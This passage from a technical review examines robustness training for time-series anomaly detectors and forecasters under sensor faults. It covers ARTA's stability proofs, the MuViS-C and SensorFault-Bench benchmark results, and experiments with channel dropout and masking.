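Salt-and-pepper noise is a rough model of isolated spikes, but the amounts are extreme. In a dataset with 38 sensors, corrupting 1% of values affects about a third of all time steps, a hundred times the spike rate at the weather stations in the field records. The tests leave out the longer faults that caused most of the damage at those stations, such as bursts of missing data, dead channels and stuck sensors, even though ARTA's training resembles a gap filled with averages more than any other fault.

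### The stability theorems

The paper's appendix proves that the anomaly score cannot change too much under certain perturbations. The proofs assume a Lipschitz bound, which means that the score A changes by at most L times the size of any change in the input:

$$|A(X_1) - A(X_2)| \le L\,\lVert X_1 - X_2\rVert_1$$

The first theorem takes a fixed mask M and adds a disturbance of at most ε to every reading before masking. The disturbance survives only where the mask keeps the reading, so its total size after masking is at most ε times the sum of the mask values. Multiplying by L gives

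$$|A(\tilde X_\delta) - A(\tilde X)| \le L\,\varepsilon\,\lVert M\rVert_1$$

where the number of sensors is part of L. The proof does not use the training procedure at all. An untrained network with the same L would satisfy the theorem equally well, and a network trained on Gaussian noise might have a smaller L and a stronger guarantee. Spectral normalization is meant to enforce the bound, and an engineer can add it to any of the training recipes.

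A sparser mask gives a tighter bound only because fewer readings reach the detector. ARTA applies no mask in use, so every mask value is effectively 1 and the bound becomes 100Lε, which is just the original assumption applied to a disturbance of ε at every step.

The theorem also treats the replacement values B as fixed, but the algorithm computes them from the window. If a sensor reads ε too high throughout the window, its mean also rises by ε. The masked window then shifts by ε at every step, including the masked ones, so the total change can exceed the ε‖M‖₁ used in the proof. The theorem therefore does not cover a constant offset in the method as implemented.

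The other two theorems compare different masks on the same window. If each mask's values sum to at most k, two masked versions of the window can differ by at most 2k times the largest distance between a reading and its mean, and their scores can differ by at most L times that amount. For small k, almost everything in these windows has been replaced. The clean window has a mask sum of 100, so it is not one of them, and the theorems do not limit how much the score changes when a few readings are missing. They describe the set of perturbations, and the evidence for ARTA's robustness has to come from the experiments.

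### Could robustness hide short anomalies?

Training an autoencoder to ignore short disturbances can make short anomalies easier to detect, although the same training might make another kind of detector miss them. The autoencoder detects anomalies by their reconstruction error. Suppose a sensor that normally reads about 0 jumps to 5 for one step. If the reconstruction stays at 0, the squared error at that step is 25, whereas if it copies the jump, the error is close to zero and the anomaly goes unnoticed.

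ARTA's detector loss encourages the second behavior because it compares the reconstruction of a masked window with the original. Suppose the mask replaces a normal reading of 2 with a mean of 0. A perfect detector would restore the 2 and have no training loss at that step. But the anomaly score compares the reconstruction with the masked input, so the same step would add (0 − 2)² = 4 to the score. The loss thus trains the detector to restore masked values, which raises the anomaly score of masked windows. Hojjati and Armanfard instead describe the goal as keeping the anomaly score of perturbed windows low. A loss that did this directly would train the detector to accept flat stretches as normal, and it could then miss a stuck sensor or a pause in a heartbeat.

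JuRe relies on the same principle, and Özer and colleagues tested it on artificial data where they knew the exact set of normal windows. They placed anomalies at various distances from this set and scored how closely the network's correction pointed back towards it, with 1 meaning exactly the right direction. The score rose from 0.06 for the smallest anomalies to 0.85 for the largest. A network trained on small random damage can therefore repair much larger deviations, at least when the normal data have a simple linear structure.

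The drawback of repair is false alarms. A one-step sensor error and a one-step event in the monitored process produce the same squared error of 25. An operator who wants to know about every irregularity will want both alarms, while one who cares only about the process will want the sensor-error alarm suppressed. Masking can't train a detector to distinguish the two, since the training data contain no examples of real events. Other sensors can help if they respond to the event but not to the fault, but ARTA's shared masks don't train the detector to use those sensors, because the masks hide all sensors at the same moment.

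Averaging can hide short anomalies more directly than the training can. ARTA's score is the mean squared error over all time steps and sensors. With 25 sensors, a window has 2,500 values, so the one-step jump of 5 adds at most 25/2,500 = 0.01 to the score, even if the reconstruction reproduces none of it. A shift of 1 that lasts the whole window in the same sensor adds up to 0.04. Using the largest error in the window instead of the average would catch the jump but would also cause more false alarms from ordinary spikes.

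The main experiments barely test very short anomalies because the ten datasets contain few of them. Average anomaly lengths range from 34 steps in GECCO, the water-quality dataset, to 1,847 in one of the heart collections. The full method had its lowest score on GECCO, 0.20, but the autoencoder without a generator scored only 0.06. Training against masks evidently did not hide anomalies of a few dozen steps.

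TSB-AD does include shorter anomalies. *LEAP* (2026) lists 17 sources for TSB-AD's multivariate series, and the seven that Hojjati and Armanfard left out include TAO, a collection of environmental measurements. According to *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), anomalies in the benchmark's single-channel version of TAO last 1.1 steps on average. Testing on such data, with and without the generator, would most directly check whether robustness conflicts with detection.

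A separate experiment on single-channel data hints at such a conflict. On a set of stock-trading records whose anomalies include abrupt price movements, ARTA had a VUS-PR of 0.77, while the forecasting models TimesFM and Chronos both reached 0.99. Liu and Paparrizos had found these two models to be among the three best at detecting single-point anomalies. ARTA's masks may not be the cause, since another pretrained model, OFA, scored 0.76 without them. Any autoencoder that averages its error over 100 steps will dilute the effect of a sudden jump, while a forecaster that predicts one step at a time reacts to it immediately.

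## Benchmarks that inject sensor faults

Two benchmarks from 2026 simulate the long-lasting faults that Hojjati and Armanfard's tests left out, and compare several ways of training the same model. MuViS-C (Brandt et al., September) covers models that estimate a quantity's current value from other sensors, and SensorFault-Bench (Windmann et al., May) covers forecasting. Both include global adversarial training with PGD and at least one form of random damage. Neither includes sparse adversarial training, so they can show how well its alternatives handle realistic faults but not whether it would do better.

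### How MuViS-C tests a model

The nine datasets come from six fields. Models estimate two kinds of particle pollution in Beijing, a battery's state of charge, a person's heart rate, a chemical concentration in a simulated plant, a car's tire temperature, and the sideways speed of race cars in three recordings. Windows have 20 to 512 time steps and 6 to 33 channels. Each model returns one number per window, and Brandt and colleagues measure the model's root mean squared error (RMSE).

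They scale every channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then inject one fault into one channel of the test data. Severity takes twenty evenly spaced values from 0.05 to 1. The heart-rate task, with six channels, therefore has 10 × 6 × 20 = 1,200 fault conditions.

| Fault | Effect on the channel at full severity |
|---|---|
| Bias | Adds 3 to every reading |
| Noise | Adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3 |
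| Scaling | Multiplies every reading by 3 |
| Time-varying scaling | Multiplies by a factor that rises from 1 to 3 over the window |
| Linear drift | Adds an offset that rises steadily from 0 to 3 |
| Nonlinear drift | Adds an offset that rises from 0 to 3, slowly at first |
| Outliers | Shifts 30% of readings by random amounts between −3 and 3 |
| Hard trimming | Replaces every reading with the channel's mean |
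| Soft trimming | Shrinks every reading to 40% of its distance from the mean |
| Stuck value | Replaces every reading with 3 |

Most of these faults last for the whole window, and none consists of a single spike or a short gap. Outliers are the only brief faults, but at full severity they change about 154 of the 512 heart-rate readings in the affected channel.

The first of the benchmark's three measures is the mean error under faults, mPC. The second, rPC, divides it by the clean error and is the relative degradation:

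$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|\,|\mathcal C|\,|\mathcal S|}\sum_{d,c,s}\text{RMSE}_{d,c,s}, \qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The sum runs over fault types d, channels c and severities s. The third measure, the crossing severity, is the lowest severity at which some fault in some channel makes the model no better than always predicting the average of the training data. It identifies a model's weakest point, which the two averages can hide.

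Because the datasets have different units, Brandt and colleagues divide each model's error by the best model's error on the same dataset, then take the geometric mean across the nine datasets. A normalized error of 1 would mean that a model was the best on all of them.

### Four versions of one transformer

The main comparison of training perturbations uses four versions of a transformer called TST. These include a plain version trained on clean windows, a version trained on batches in which PGD has altered a quarter or half of the windows, and a version that uses channel dropout.

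The fourth version uses F2F, a method described in *From Faults to Features* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2025). F2F first pretrains the network to reconstruct clean windows from damaged ones. The damage falls on randomly placed segments and consists of zeros, a constant bias or Gaussian noise. After 600 passes through the data, F2F freezes the pretrained part and trains only a new output layer on the actual task. Its training damage is therefore localized and random, unlike PGD's diffuse, worst-case perturbations.

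| Model | Relative degradation | Normalized error under faults | Normalized clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 1.716 | 1.476 | 1.329 |
| PGD | 1.253 | 1.430 | 1.764 |
| Channel dropout | 1.482 | 1.618 | 1.687 |
| F2F | 1.272 | 1.318 | 1.601 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1.281 | 1.202 | 1.449 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.385 | 1.162 | 1.297 |

Faults raised the plain transformer's error by 72% on average, PGD's by 25% and F2F's by 27%. By this measure, diffuse adversarial training and localized random damage worked about equally well. However, all three robust versions started from a higher error on clean data than the plain transformer, and PGD started from the highest.

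### Why PGD leads on one measure and F2F on another

PGD's clean error is 1.764/1.329 = 1.33 times the plain transformer's. Multiplying this by PGD's relative degradation of 1.253 gives an error under faults of 1.66 times the plain transformer's clean error. The plain transformer's own error under faults is 1.72 in the same units, so PGD's is only 3% lower. F2F's error rises from 1.20 to 1.53 under faults, which is 11% below the plain transformer's. Channel dropout's rises from 1.27 to 1.88, which is 10% above it.

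PGD has the lowest relative degradation partly because this measure divides by clean error, and PGD's clean error is large. F2F has the lowest error under faults of the four because it loses less clean accuracy than PGD and has nearly the same relative robustness.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how common faults must be before robust training reduces average error. Suppose one channel is faulty for a share p of the time, with severities distributed as in the benchmark. The plain transformer's average error is then (1 − p) + 1.72p, and F2F's is 1.20(1 − p) + 1.53p. F2F is more accurate overall than the plain transformer only if p exceeds about 53%, and PGD only if p exceeds about 86%. In a system with six independent sensors, at least one is faulty 53% of the time if each is faulty about 12% of the time. The thresholds would be lower if large errors did disproportionate harm,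 and they vary a lot between datasets.

PGD lowered relative degradation on all nine datasets but lowered the error under faults on only four. Its largest gain was on tire temperature, where the error under faults was 4.57, compared with 8.17 for the plain transformer. Without that dataset, which has only 280 test windows, PGD's average error under faults would be about 4% higher than the plain transformer's. F2F cut the error on the battery data by more than half, and without that dataset its 11% advantage would shrink to 2%. On the heart-rate and chemical-plant data, F2F's average error under faults was higher than the error from always predicting the training average.

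The measures differ most on the heart-rate task. Faults more than doubled the error of ModernTCN, a convolutional network, giving it the worst relative degradation of the nine models. Its error under faults was still the lowest, at 5.3 beats per minute. PGD's error rose by only 18%, but that was from 13.1 to 15.4 beats per minute. ModernTCN is therefore the best choice for getting a usable heart rate from a watch with a bad sensor.

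The models compare differently again on crossing severity, the fault severity at which a model becomes worse than the constant prediction. F2F never crossed on the battery and race-car data, but it crossed at the lowest severity on heart rate and the chemical plant. PGD crossed at the lowest severity on tire temperature, despite its very good average results there. The differences in crossing severity across all nine models were not statistically significant. The differences in error under faults among the four transformers were not significant either, but PGD ranked significantly better than the plain version on relative degradation.

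### Results by type of fault

Each cell in the next table gives relative degradation first and normalized error under that fault second.

| Fault | Plain | PGD | Channel dropout | F2F | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 1.34 / 1.42 | 1.18 / 1.66 | 1.37 / 1.83 | 1.13 / 1.44 | 1.07 / 1.23 |
| Noise | 1.84 / 1.55 | 1.35 / 1.50 | 1.89 / 2.02 | 1.53 / 1.55 | 1.26 / 1.15 |
| Bias | 2.28 / 1.72 | 1.43 / 1.43 | 1.75 / 1.68 | 1.37 / 1.24 | 1.55 / 1.27 |
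| Stuck value | 2.53 / 1.73 | 1.51 / 1.37 | 1.73 / 1.50 | 1.46 / 1.20 | 1.63 / 1.22 |

Robust training helped mainly against faults that shift a whole channel. F2F cut the error under stuck-value faults by 31% and PGD cut it by 21%, and the gains against bias were almost as large. Against outliers, the fault closest to the spikes that motivate sparse training, the plain transformer had a lower error than all three robust versions. Outliers raised its error relatively little, so the robust versions could not gain enough to offset their higher error on clean data.

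PGD's lower sensitivity to bias and higher clean error fit the linear theory, in which reducing sensitivity to an offset also reduces accuracy on real changes. F2F was less sensitive to bias than PGD and had lower clean error, possibly because reconstructing a damaged segment trains the network to compare a sensor with the others.

Channel dropout made the transformer worse under noise, raising its error by about 30%. Training with zeroed channels probably prepares a network for a missing signal but not for a noisy one. If a separate detector finds the fault and software replaces the channel with its mean, the input looks just like the training data. In this test, channel dropout had a relative degradation of 1.034, compared with 1.208 for F2F, 1.275 for PGD and 1.718 for the plain version. It also had the lowest error of all nine models, despite its higher error on clean data.

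*Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested whether training a robot controller on black camera images prepares it for a camera that freezes during use. Using black images in 20% of the training samples raised the success rate from 2.7% to 53.0% when the scene camera froze and from 0% to 30.0% when the wrist camera froze. Training on missing data can therefore help with stuck data, but the controller still failed in nearly half of the scene-camera trials and 70% of the wrist-camera trials.

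### Boosted trees without robust training

XGBoost and CatBoost, which build large sets of decision trees, had lower errors under faults than any version of the transformer, even though Brandt and colleagues trained them only on clean data. XGBoost's relative degradation was also close to that of PGD and F2F.

A likely reason is that a decision tree compares individual readings with thresholds. Once a reading passes the highest threshold, pushing it further has no effect on the output. This limits the harm from a wrong reading, much as truncation does for the classifiers in the theory section. Consistent with this, XGBoost's lead was clearest on outliers and noise. F2F was slightly better under bias and stuck values, where a false reading may look plausible.

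An engineer may therefore gain more by switching to boosted trees than by choosing between training perturbations. But CatBoost's error on clean heart-rate data was nearly four times that of ModernTCN, so boosted trees are not a good choice for every signal.

### How far the comparison isolates the perturbation

F2F and PGD differ in more than how they corrupt the training inputs. F2F also adds 600 passes of pretraining, learns to reconstruct the input, and keeps most of the network frozen afterwards. Running the same pretraining with noise over the whole window would show whether the localized segments matter, but MuViS-C does not include this comparison.

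PGD's limit of at most 0.3 per value was also small, since the bias fault exceeds it at 18 of 20 severities. Brandt and colleagues chose the limit and the other PGD settings by testing candidates on validation data with three of the benchmark's fault types: bias, noise and a channel stuck at its mean. F2F trains on close relatives of the same three faults, so neither method's result measures only transfer to new faults. Among the faults that neither method used directly, F2F did better on drift and PGD did better on scaling.

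The tuning may also have increased PGD's clean error. Brandt and colleagues describe their tuning score as rewarding both low clean error and robustness. It divides the clean error by R, the geometric mean of the ratios of clean error to error under each fault:

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{clean}}}{R} = \text{geometric mean of the errors under the tuning faults}$$

The clean error cancels out of the score, so accuracy on clean data has no separate weight. Using a score that weighted it separately might have led to weaker perturbations and a smaller penalty.

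Brandt and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so another random seed could change the ranking of versions with similar results, such as PGD and F2F on relative degradation.

### SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues trained their forecasters with three seeds and tested each method on several architectures. Two of their four tasks are to forecast Beijing's fine-particle pollution and a wind turbine's power six hours ahead. The other two are to forecast all seven channels of an electricity transformer (ETTh1) and readings from all 862 freeway sensors (Traffic) 96 hours ahead.

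At full severity, the eight faults include a constant offset of 0.75 standard deviations, a signal reduced to a quarter of its original size, noise of standard deviation 1 and a spike of 7.5. Two timing faults stretch or compress half the window. A stuck sensor can repeat its last reading for almost the whole window. When data are missing, software fills the gap with the last valid reading, so the model has no sign of the gap.

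For each of eight faults, Windmann and colleagues draw severities evenly between 0 and 1 and divide the model's mean squared error under the fault by its error on clean data. The model's score is the largest of the eight ratios, which they call worst-scenario degradation. They report it alongside the clean error and the error under the worst fault.

They compare each method with ordinary training on the same architecture, using five architectures from a linear model to a transformer. The methods include PGD, noise training, randomized smoothing and fault augmentation, which means training on simulated faults. Fault augmentation uses seven fault types that do not appear in the test: two kinds of drift, two kinds of scaling, two kinds of trimming, and packet loss. Because the training and test faults differ, the benchmark is a better test of transfer than MuViS-C, although some training faults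 closely resemble test faults. For example, packet loss repeats the last reading over short bursts, and the test's missing-data fault does much the same over one longer gap.

### Which methods transferred

The first row of the table gives the average worst-scenario degradation after ordinary training with the first seed. The other rows give the average change in this degradation that each method caused, as a range over three seeds. Negative numbers mean less degradation.

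| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (level) | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| PGD | −0.34 to −0.14 | −0.10 to −0.03 | about 0 | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| Noise training | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.06 to −0.03 | about 0 | 0 to +0.01 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.22 to +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | about 0 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Smoothing only | −0.04 to 0 | 0 to +0.01 | about 0 | about −0.02 |
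| Ensemble | −0.42 to +0.09 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.01 to 0 | about −0.02 |
| RevIN | +0.04 to +0.10 | +0.04 to +0.14 | +0.12 to +0.13 | +0.27 to +0.29 |

PGD and noise training helped consistently on the two single-target tasks. On the Beijing data with the first seed, PGD reduced the relative increase in error from 38% to about 25%. It raised clean error by about 1% on the Beijing data and lowered it slightly on the wind data. Noise training reduced the relative increase in error by a similar amount on the Beijing data but raised clean error there by 6% to 8%, mostly because of one architecture.

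PGD lowered the worst-fault error more in absolute terms than noise training did, on both tasks and with all three seeds. This is some evidence that searching for damaging perturbations is better than drawing them at random when both are diffuse. But the margin was small, and Windmann and colleagues did not match the sizes of the two perturbations.

Neither method reduced degradation on ETTh1 or Traffic, and the type of fault is a likely reason. Both methods train on small changes spread over the window, which are close to noise. On the single-target tasks, noise was the worst fault for six of the ten trained models, and an offset or a weakened signal was the worst for the other four. On ETTh1 and Traffic, the worst fault for every trained model was a stuck sensor or missing data. A stuck sensor's reading stays frozen for hours, which does not resemble the changes used in training.

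The worst fault also depends on which channels the model forecasts. When Windmann and colleagues retrained the models to forecast only oil temperature from the same seven ETTh1 channels, the worst fault at the 96-hour horizon changed from stuck or missing data to noise or a weakened signal for all seven architectures they tested. A model that must forecast every channel has to predict even those that have stopped reporting, and can't get around this by relying on sensors that still work.

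Fault augmentation transferred less reliably than its realistic training data would suggest. Its gain on Traffic came mainly from PatchTST, a transformer, while it increased the degradation of a recurrent network with every seed. On the Beijing and wind data, its average effect changed sign between seeds. When Windmann and colleagues chose its settings using validation data with faults instead of clean validation data, its reduction in degradation grew from 0.04 to 0.09 on the Beijing data and from 0.03 to 0.07 on Traffic. However, the validation data contained the same fault types as the test, which weakens the separation between training and test faults.

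Smoothing had almost no effect on forecasters that had not trained on noise, as the theory predicts for nearly linear models. Its small gain on Traffic is misleading. For PatchTST, smoothing raised both the clean error and the worst-fault error, and relative degradation fell by about 0.1 only because the clean error rose by a larger proportion.

RevIN, which rescales each channel by its mean and standard deviation in the window, lowered the clean error on ETTh1 and Traffic but increased degradation under faults on every dataset with every seed. This may be because a persistent fault distorts the mean and standard deviation, which RevIN uses both to scale its input and to restore its forecast.

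PGD helped less when the faults were milder. When Windmann and colleagues sampled mild faults more often, lowering the average severity from one half to one third, PGD's reduction in degradation fell from 0.14 to 0.06 on the Beijing data and from 0.06 to 0.02 on the wind data.

### Spikes and level shifts

The most useful result on spikes in SensorFault-Bench is a difference between training seeds. On the Beijing data, PatchTST had a worst-scenario degradation of about 1.4 with two seeds and 3.46 with the third, with nearly the same clean error each time. With the third seed, selection on clean validation data had picked a version highly sensitive to a single spike.

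Windmann and colleagues then examined 14 PatchTST configurations with almost equal validation loss. Spikes were the worst fault for four of them, with an average degradation of 2.39, while noise was the worst for the other ten, with an average of 1.33. These four had a larger network and a higher learning rate. Clean accuracy did not reveal this difference, which supports the concern behind sparse training that a model can depend too much on a few readings.

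Diffuse training corrected this only partly. With the same seed, the degradation of PatchTST was about 2.4 after PGD and 2.3 after noise training, still far above its usual level. An ensemble reduced it to about 1.4. This is one architecture on one dataset, and the selected settings can differ between methods, but it shows a clear weakness that sparse adversarial training could have targeted.

TSRBench tests forecasting models on spikes and level shifts of adjustable severity, so it covers both brief and lasting disturbances. *Local Geometry Attention for Time Series Forecasting Under Realistic Corruptions* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark along with an attention mechanism that measures similarity between points according to the local shape of the data. A model with this mechanism degraded less than other transformers and a linear model. The improvement comes from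 the architecture, which suggests, like the results for boosted trees, that training is not the only way to reduce the effect of outliers. It does not show which training perturbation works best. A direct comparison would train one version of a forecaster on sparse perturbations and another on diffuse ones, then test both on TSRBench's spikes and level shifts.

### Where MuViS-C and SensorFault-Bench agree

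In both benchmarks, global adversarial training made single-output models less sensitive to faults in relative terms, even though its perturbations do not resemble most of those faults. The best method also depended on the dataset, and relative degradation could fall even when the actual error rose. The two sets of results are not fully independent, since Jens Brandt and Alexander Windmann are authors of both papers. Brandt also helped develop F2F.

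The benchmark results seem to conflict on training with simulated faults, which worked well in F2F but inconsistently as fault augmentation. F2F's training damage may be closer to its test faults. Alternatively, the benefit may come from learning to repair the input, which F2F does during pretraining and fault augmentation does not. If so, the repair task may matter more than where the damage falls. The same may be true of the anomaly detectors ARTA and JuRe.

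The benchmarks' results differ most in how PGD affects error on clean data. PGD raised clean error by an average of 33% in MuViS-C, while in SensorFault-Bench its average effect on each dataset ranged from a 3% reduction to a 1% increase. The benchmarks use different error measures, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Tuning may explain some of it, because Windmann and colleagues selected models by clean error. It is probably not the main reason, since selecting models by their error under faults instead changed PGD's average clean error by at most 0.005 on the wind, ETTh1 and Traffic data.

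The amount of training data may matter more. In MuViS-C, PGD lowered the clean error on the three smallest datasets, which have between 1,384 and 11,918 training windows. It raised the error by roughly 40% to 90% on the next five, which have 33,520 to 199,827 windows, and made almost no difference on the largest, which is simulated. SensorFault-Bench trained every model on 10,000 windows, a size similar to the datasets on which PGD helped in MuViS-C. With little data, small adversarial perturbations may prevent enough overfitting to offset the error they would otherwise add. The datasets differ in many other ways, so an engineer could test this by training with and without PGD on increasing amounts of the same data.

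## Experiments with random masking and dropout

Random masking and channel dropout produce localized perturbations without the compute-intensive search used in sparse adversarial training. Several recent experiments measure how much protection these random perturbations give, but hardly any compare them with perturbations found by search.

### Dropping whole input variables

Many forecasting models predict one series with the help of others, called exogenous variables. A model of electricity prices, for example, may also receive forecasts of demand and generation. Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, trained five such models with and without channel dropout on these variables. At each training step, dropout set each exogenous variable to zero for the whole window with probability 0.3. It divided the remaining ones by 0.7 to keep the expected input the same, and left the history of the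 target series unchanged.

The data cover hourly prices in five electricity markets, daily water levels in a Chilean reservoir, and readings from a weather station. At test time, Hu and Ai corrupted all the exogenous variables at once by adding Gaussian noise as large as each variable's normal variation, shifting them by 3 to 24 time steps, or setting them to zero.

Each score is the percentage difference between a model's squared error and that of PatchTST, which received only the history of the target series. A score of +32% means that the model's error is 32% above this baseline, so ignoring the exogenous variables would have been better. The table gives the scores on electricity prices, first without dropout and then with it.

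| Model | No damage | Noise | Misalignment | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | −28 → −26 | +32 → +3 | +25 → −8 | +24 → −4 |
| TimeXer | −18 → −17 | +34 → +25 | +19 → +7 | +28 → +13 |
| BoundEx | −17 → −12 | +29 → +11 | +1 → −1 | +28 → +4 |
| iTransformer | +16 → +10 | +62 → +31 | +61 → +31 | +52 → +35 |
| CrossLinear | +16 → +17 | +62 → +32 | +49 → +24 | +51 → +29 |

Dropout lowered the error of every model under every kind of damage. DAG, a network that models correlations over time and between variables, benefited most and lost little accuracy on clean data. Dropout lowers DAG's average error if noise affects its exogenous variables in more than about 5% of forecasts. In MuViS-C, F2F lowered average error only if a fault was present more than half the time, although the faults there affected only one channel.

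DAG scored −4% with all exogenous variables missing, which shows that it uses the target's history better than PatchTST does. The baseline therefore understates how well DAG could do by ignoring the exogenous variables. DAG did worse with noisy variables (+3%) than with none, so an operator who notices the noise would do better to blank them out. Misaligned variables were still useful (−8%).

The results in the other two domains were weaker. Dropout lowered the error in 24 of 30 comparisons, often only slightly. On the weather data, DAG was better than the baseline under all three kinds of damage even without dropout. Dropout improved its scores under noise and missing variables by at most two points, while its lead over the baseline shrank from 44% to 39% on clean data and from 19% to 13% under misalignment. iTransformer's error under misalignment rose from 107% to 138% above the baseline,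 but the model failed to train properly with two of the five random seeds.

Dropout could not always replace a suitable architecture. Hu and Ai built BoundEx with a fallback path that preserves the forecast made from the target's history. With neither the fallback nor dropout, its error under noise was 81% above the baseline on electricity prices. The fallback alone reduced this to 29%, dropout alone to 26%, and both together to 11%. On the reservoir data, the fallback alone reduced the excess error from 166% to 2%, while dropout alone reduced it only to 116%.

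Hu and Ai's results show that random damage to whole channels can protect against noise spread over all of them. They do not show that it protects better than training on noise or on adversarial perturbations, because Hu and Ai did not train any models in those ways.

### The dropout rate

Hu and Ai also varied the dropout rate for DAG and BoundEx. Each cell gives the score on clean data, then the score under noise.

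| Dropout rate | DAG, electricity | BoundEx, electricity | DAG, weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −27.5 / +32.2 | −16.5 / +28.9 | −43.8 / −10.3 |
| 0.1 | −27.5 / +17.3 | −15.1 / +17.1 | −42.4 / −11.8 |
| 0.3 | −26.1 / +3.4 | −11.9 / +11.3 | −39.2 / −12.3 |
| 0.5 | −24.2 / −2.8 | −3.8 / +11.0 | −34.8 / −11.3 |
| 0.7 | −21.9 / −6.2 | +11.7 / +13.1 | −31.3 / −8.0 |

DAG kept gaining robustness on electricity prices up to the highest rate. For BoundEx, rates above 0.3 added almost no protection and eventually made the clean forecast worse than the baseline. The linear theory helps explain why high rates can worsen the clean forecast. With rescaling, a dropout rate of p multiplies the penalty on squared channel contributions by p/(1 − p). This factor is 0.11 at a rate of 0.1, 0.43 at 0.3 and 2.3 at 0.7, so raising the rate from 0.3 to 0.7 makes the penalty more than five times as strong.

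### Channel dropout and weak signals

In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) tested channel dropout on detectors that decide whether a window of eight channels and 256 time steps contains an event, such as a small earthquake or a machine fault. During training, Kurosawa zeroed each channel with probability 0.2 but always kept at least one. The detectors were scored by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random window with an event above a random window without one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

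The main detector, CEPHALON, has eight parallel branches and three output heads. When four of the eight sensors were missing, dropout raised its AUC from 0.741 to 0.982, with no loss on clean data. Two convolutional networks trained with the same dropout did at least as well, at 0.986 and 0.993.

The detectors differed much more under noise. The next table gives the AUC at −5 decibels, where the noise has about three times the power of the signal.

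| Detector | Channel dropout in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | Yes | 0.899 |
| CEPHALON with one branch and one head active | Yes | 0.853 |
| CEPHALON | No | 0.603 |
| Small transformer | Yes | 0.698 |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network | Yes | 0.502 |

Kurosawa concludes that dropout, not the parallel branches, is the main reason for CEPHALON's robustness to noise. But the convolutional networks were trained with the same dropout and still fell to chance, so dropout is not enough by itself. CEPHALON also trains with randomly disabled branches and heads, which the simpler networks don't have, and switching off branches at test time does not undo the effect of that training. Kurosawa gives no noise results for the simpler networks trained without channel dropout, so channel dropout may have helped them a little or not at all.

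The noise test may also let detectors use overall loudness as an easy clue to tell events from background. Kurosawa scales the noise to each window's signal power, so a loud event window apparently receives more noise than a quiet background window and remains louder. In the borehole recordings, where events differ from background mainly in amplitude, CEPHALON's AUC was slightly higher at −10 decibels (0.907) than at −5 (0.893). Adding equally strong noise to every window would remove this clue.

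### Why channel dropout can fail under noise

In MuViS-C, channel dropout did not reduce the transformer's relative degradation under noise. Brandt and colleagues removed about half the channels on average, compared with 20% for Kurosawa and 30% in Hu and Ai's main experiment. The higher rate may explain part of the transformer's higher error on clean data, since BoundEx also lost accuracy at a rate of 0.5. It explains the lack of robustness less well, because DAG resisted noise better at 0.5 than at 0.3 on electricity prices.

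Hu and Ai also never damaged the target's history, so their models always had one reliable input. The models in MuViS-C, by contrast, must estimate a quantity they never observe, and any input may fail. In the heart-rate task, only one of the six channels records the pulse directly, so the others can't fully replace it.

The linear theory suggests a third reason. Suppose a channel has a steady reading, and one model uses its last value while another averages 100 values. Dropping the channel changes both models' outputs equally, so channel dropout favors neither. But noise that is independent at each time step moves the last-value model's output ten times as much as the averaging model's. Channel dropout spreads a model's reliance across sensors but not across time steps. It therefore helps against noise when several sensors carry the same information, and helps less when a network depends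 on a few readings from one indispensable sensor.

An engineer could test the effect of the rate directly by training the MuViS-C transformer at rates from 0.1 to 0.5 and comparing the results under noise. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the remaining channels during training would show whether removing channels and adding noise complement each other.

### Scattered gaps and continuous gaps

Random masks over time can hide scattered readings or continuous stretches, and scattered gaps are easier to fill. If a program hides half the readings at random, 75% of the hidden ones still have a visible neighbor. In a ten-step gap, only the first and last readings have one. A model trained on scattered gaps can therefore succeed by interpolating between neighbors, which doesn't prepare it for a longer dropout.

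Results on wearable sensors are consistent with this. *OpenMHC* (2026) retrained two models that fill in missing readings, DLinear and BRITS. DLinear normally trains with 20% of individual readings hidden. Training it on random ten-minute gaps that covered half the data raised its skill score from −9.8 to +35.0. BRITS's score rose from +6.8 to +49.0, but its retraining also added a loss term. The DLinear comparison is cleaner, although it changed both the amount of missing data and the length of the gaps.

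Models for other signals also train on continuous gaps. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) describes a system that turns brain recordings into text. Training hides about half of each recording with 20 randomly placed masks, each covering up to 7.5% of its length. The paper argues that dropping input values independently is a weaker form of training because it never removes a continuous stretch. *Moirai 2.0* (2025), a general-purpose forecaster, masks half of its input patches, which are short runs of consecutive readings.

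The amount of masking doesn't have to match the expected damage exactly. *T1* (2026) trained a gap-filling model with 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of readings hidden. When 10% were missing at test time, the squared error was 0.023 after training at 10% or 30%, and 0.034 after training at 70%. Accuracy fell sharply only when the training and test amounts were far apart, so the model's designers chose 40% as a default for unknown conditions.

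### From black images to frozen ones

Masking an input simulates a missing signal, but not a stuck sensor, which keeps delivering a plausible one. In the robot experiments of *Blackout vs. Freeze*, training on black images raised success from about 22% to 95% when the scene camera went black, but only to 53% when it froze.

A frozen image does little harm at first. With the wrist camera frozen, the robot's movement commands were almost identical to those with working cameras for the first 20 steps (one second), but between steps 50 and 79 they pointed in unrelated directions. Duration may also explain why Jiang found frozen images fairly harmless. In those simulations the camera froze only in short bursts, which lowered the success rate by at most eight percentage points.

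After training on black images, the controller gave more attention to the working camera. To test whether this shift explained the improvement, the researchers imposed similar attention weights on an untrained controller. Success with a black scene camera rose only from 22.0% to 26.7%, so the training must also have changed how the controller uses the remaining information.

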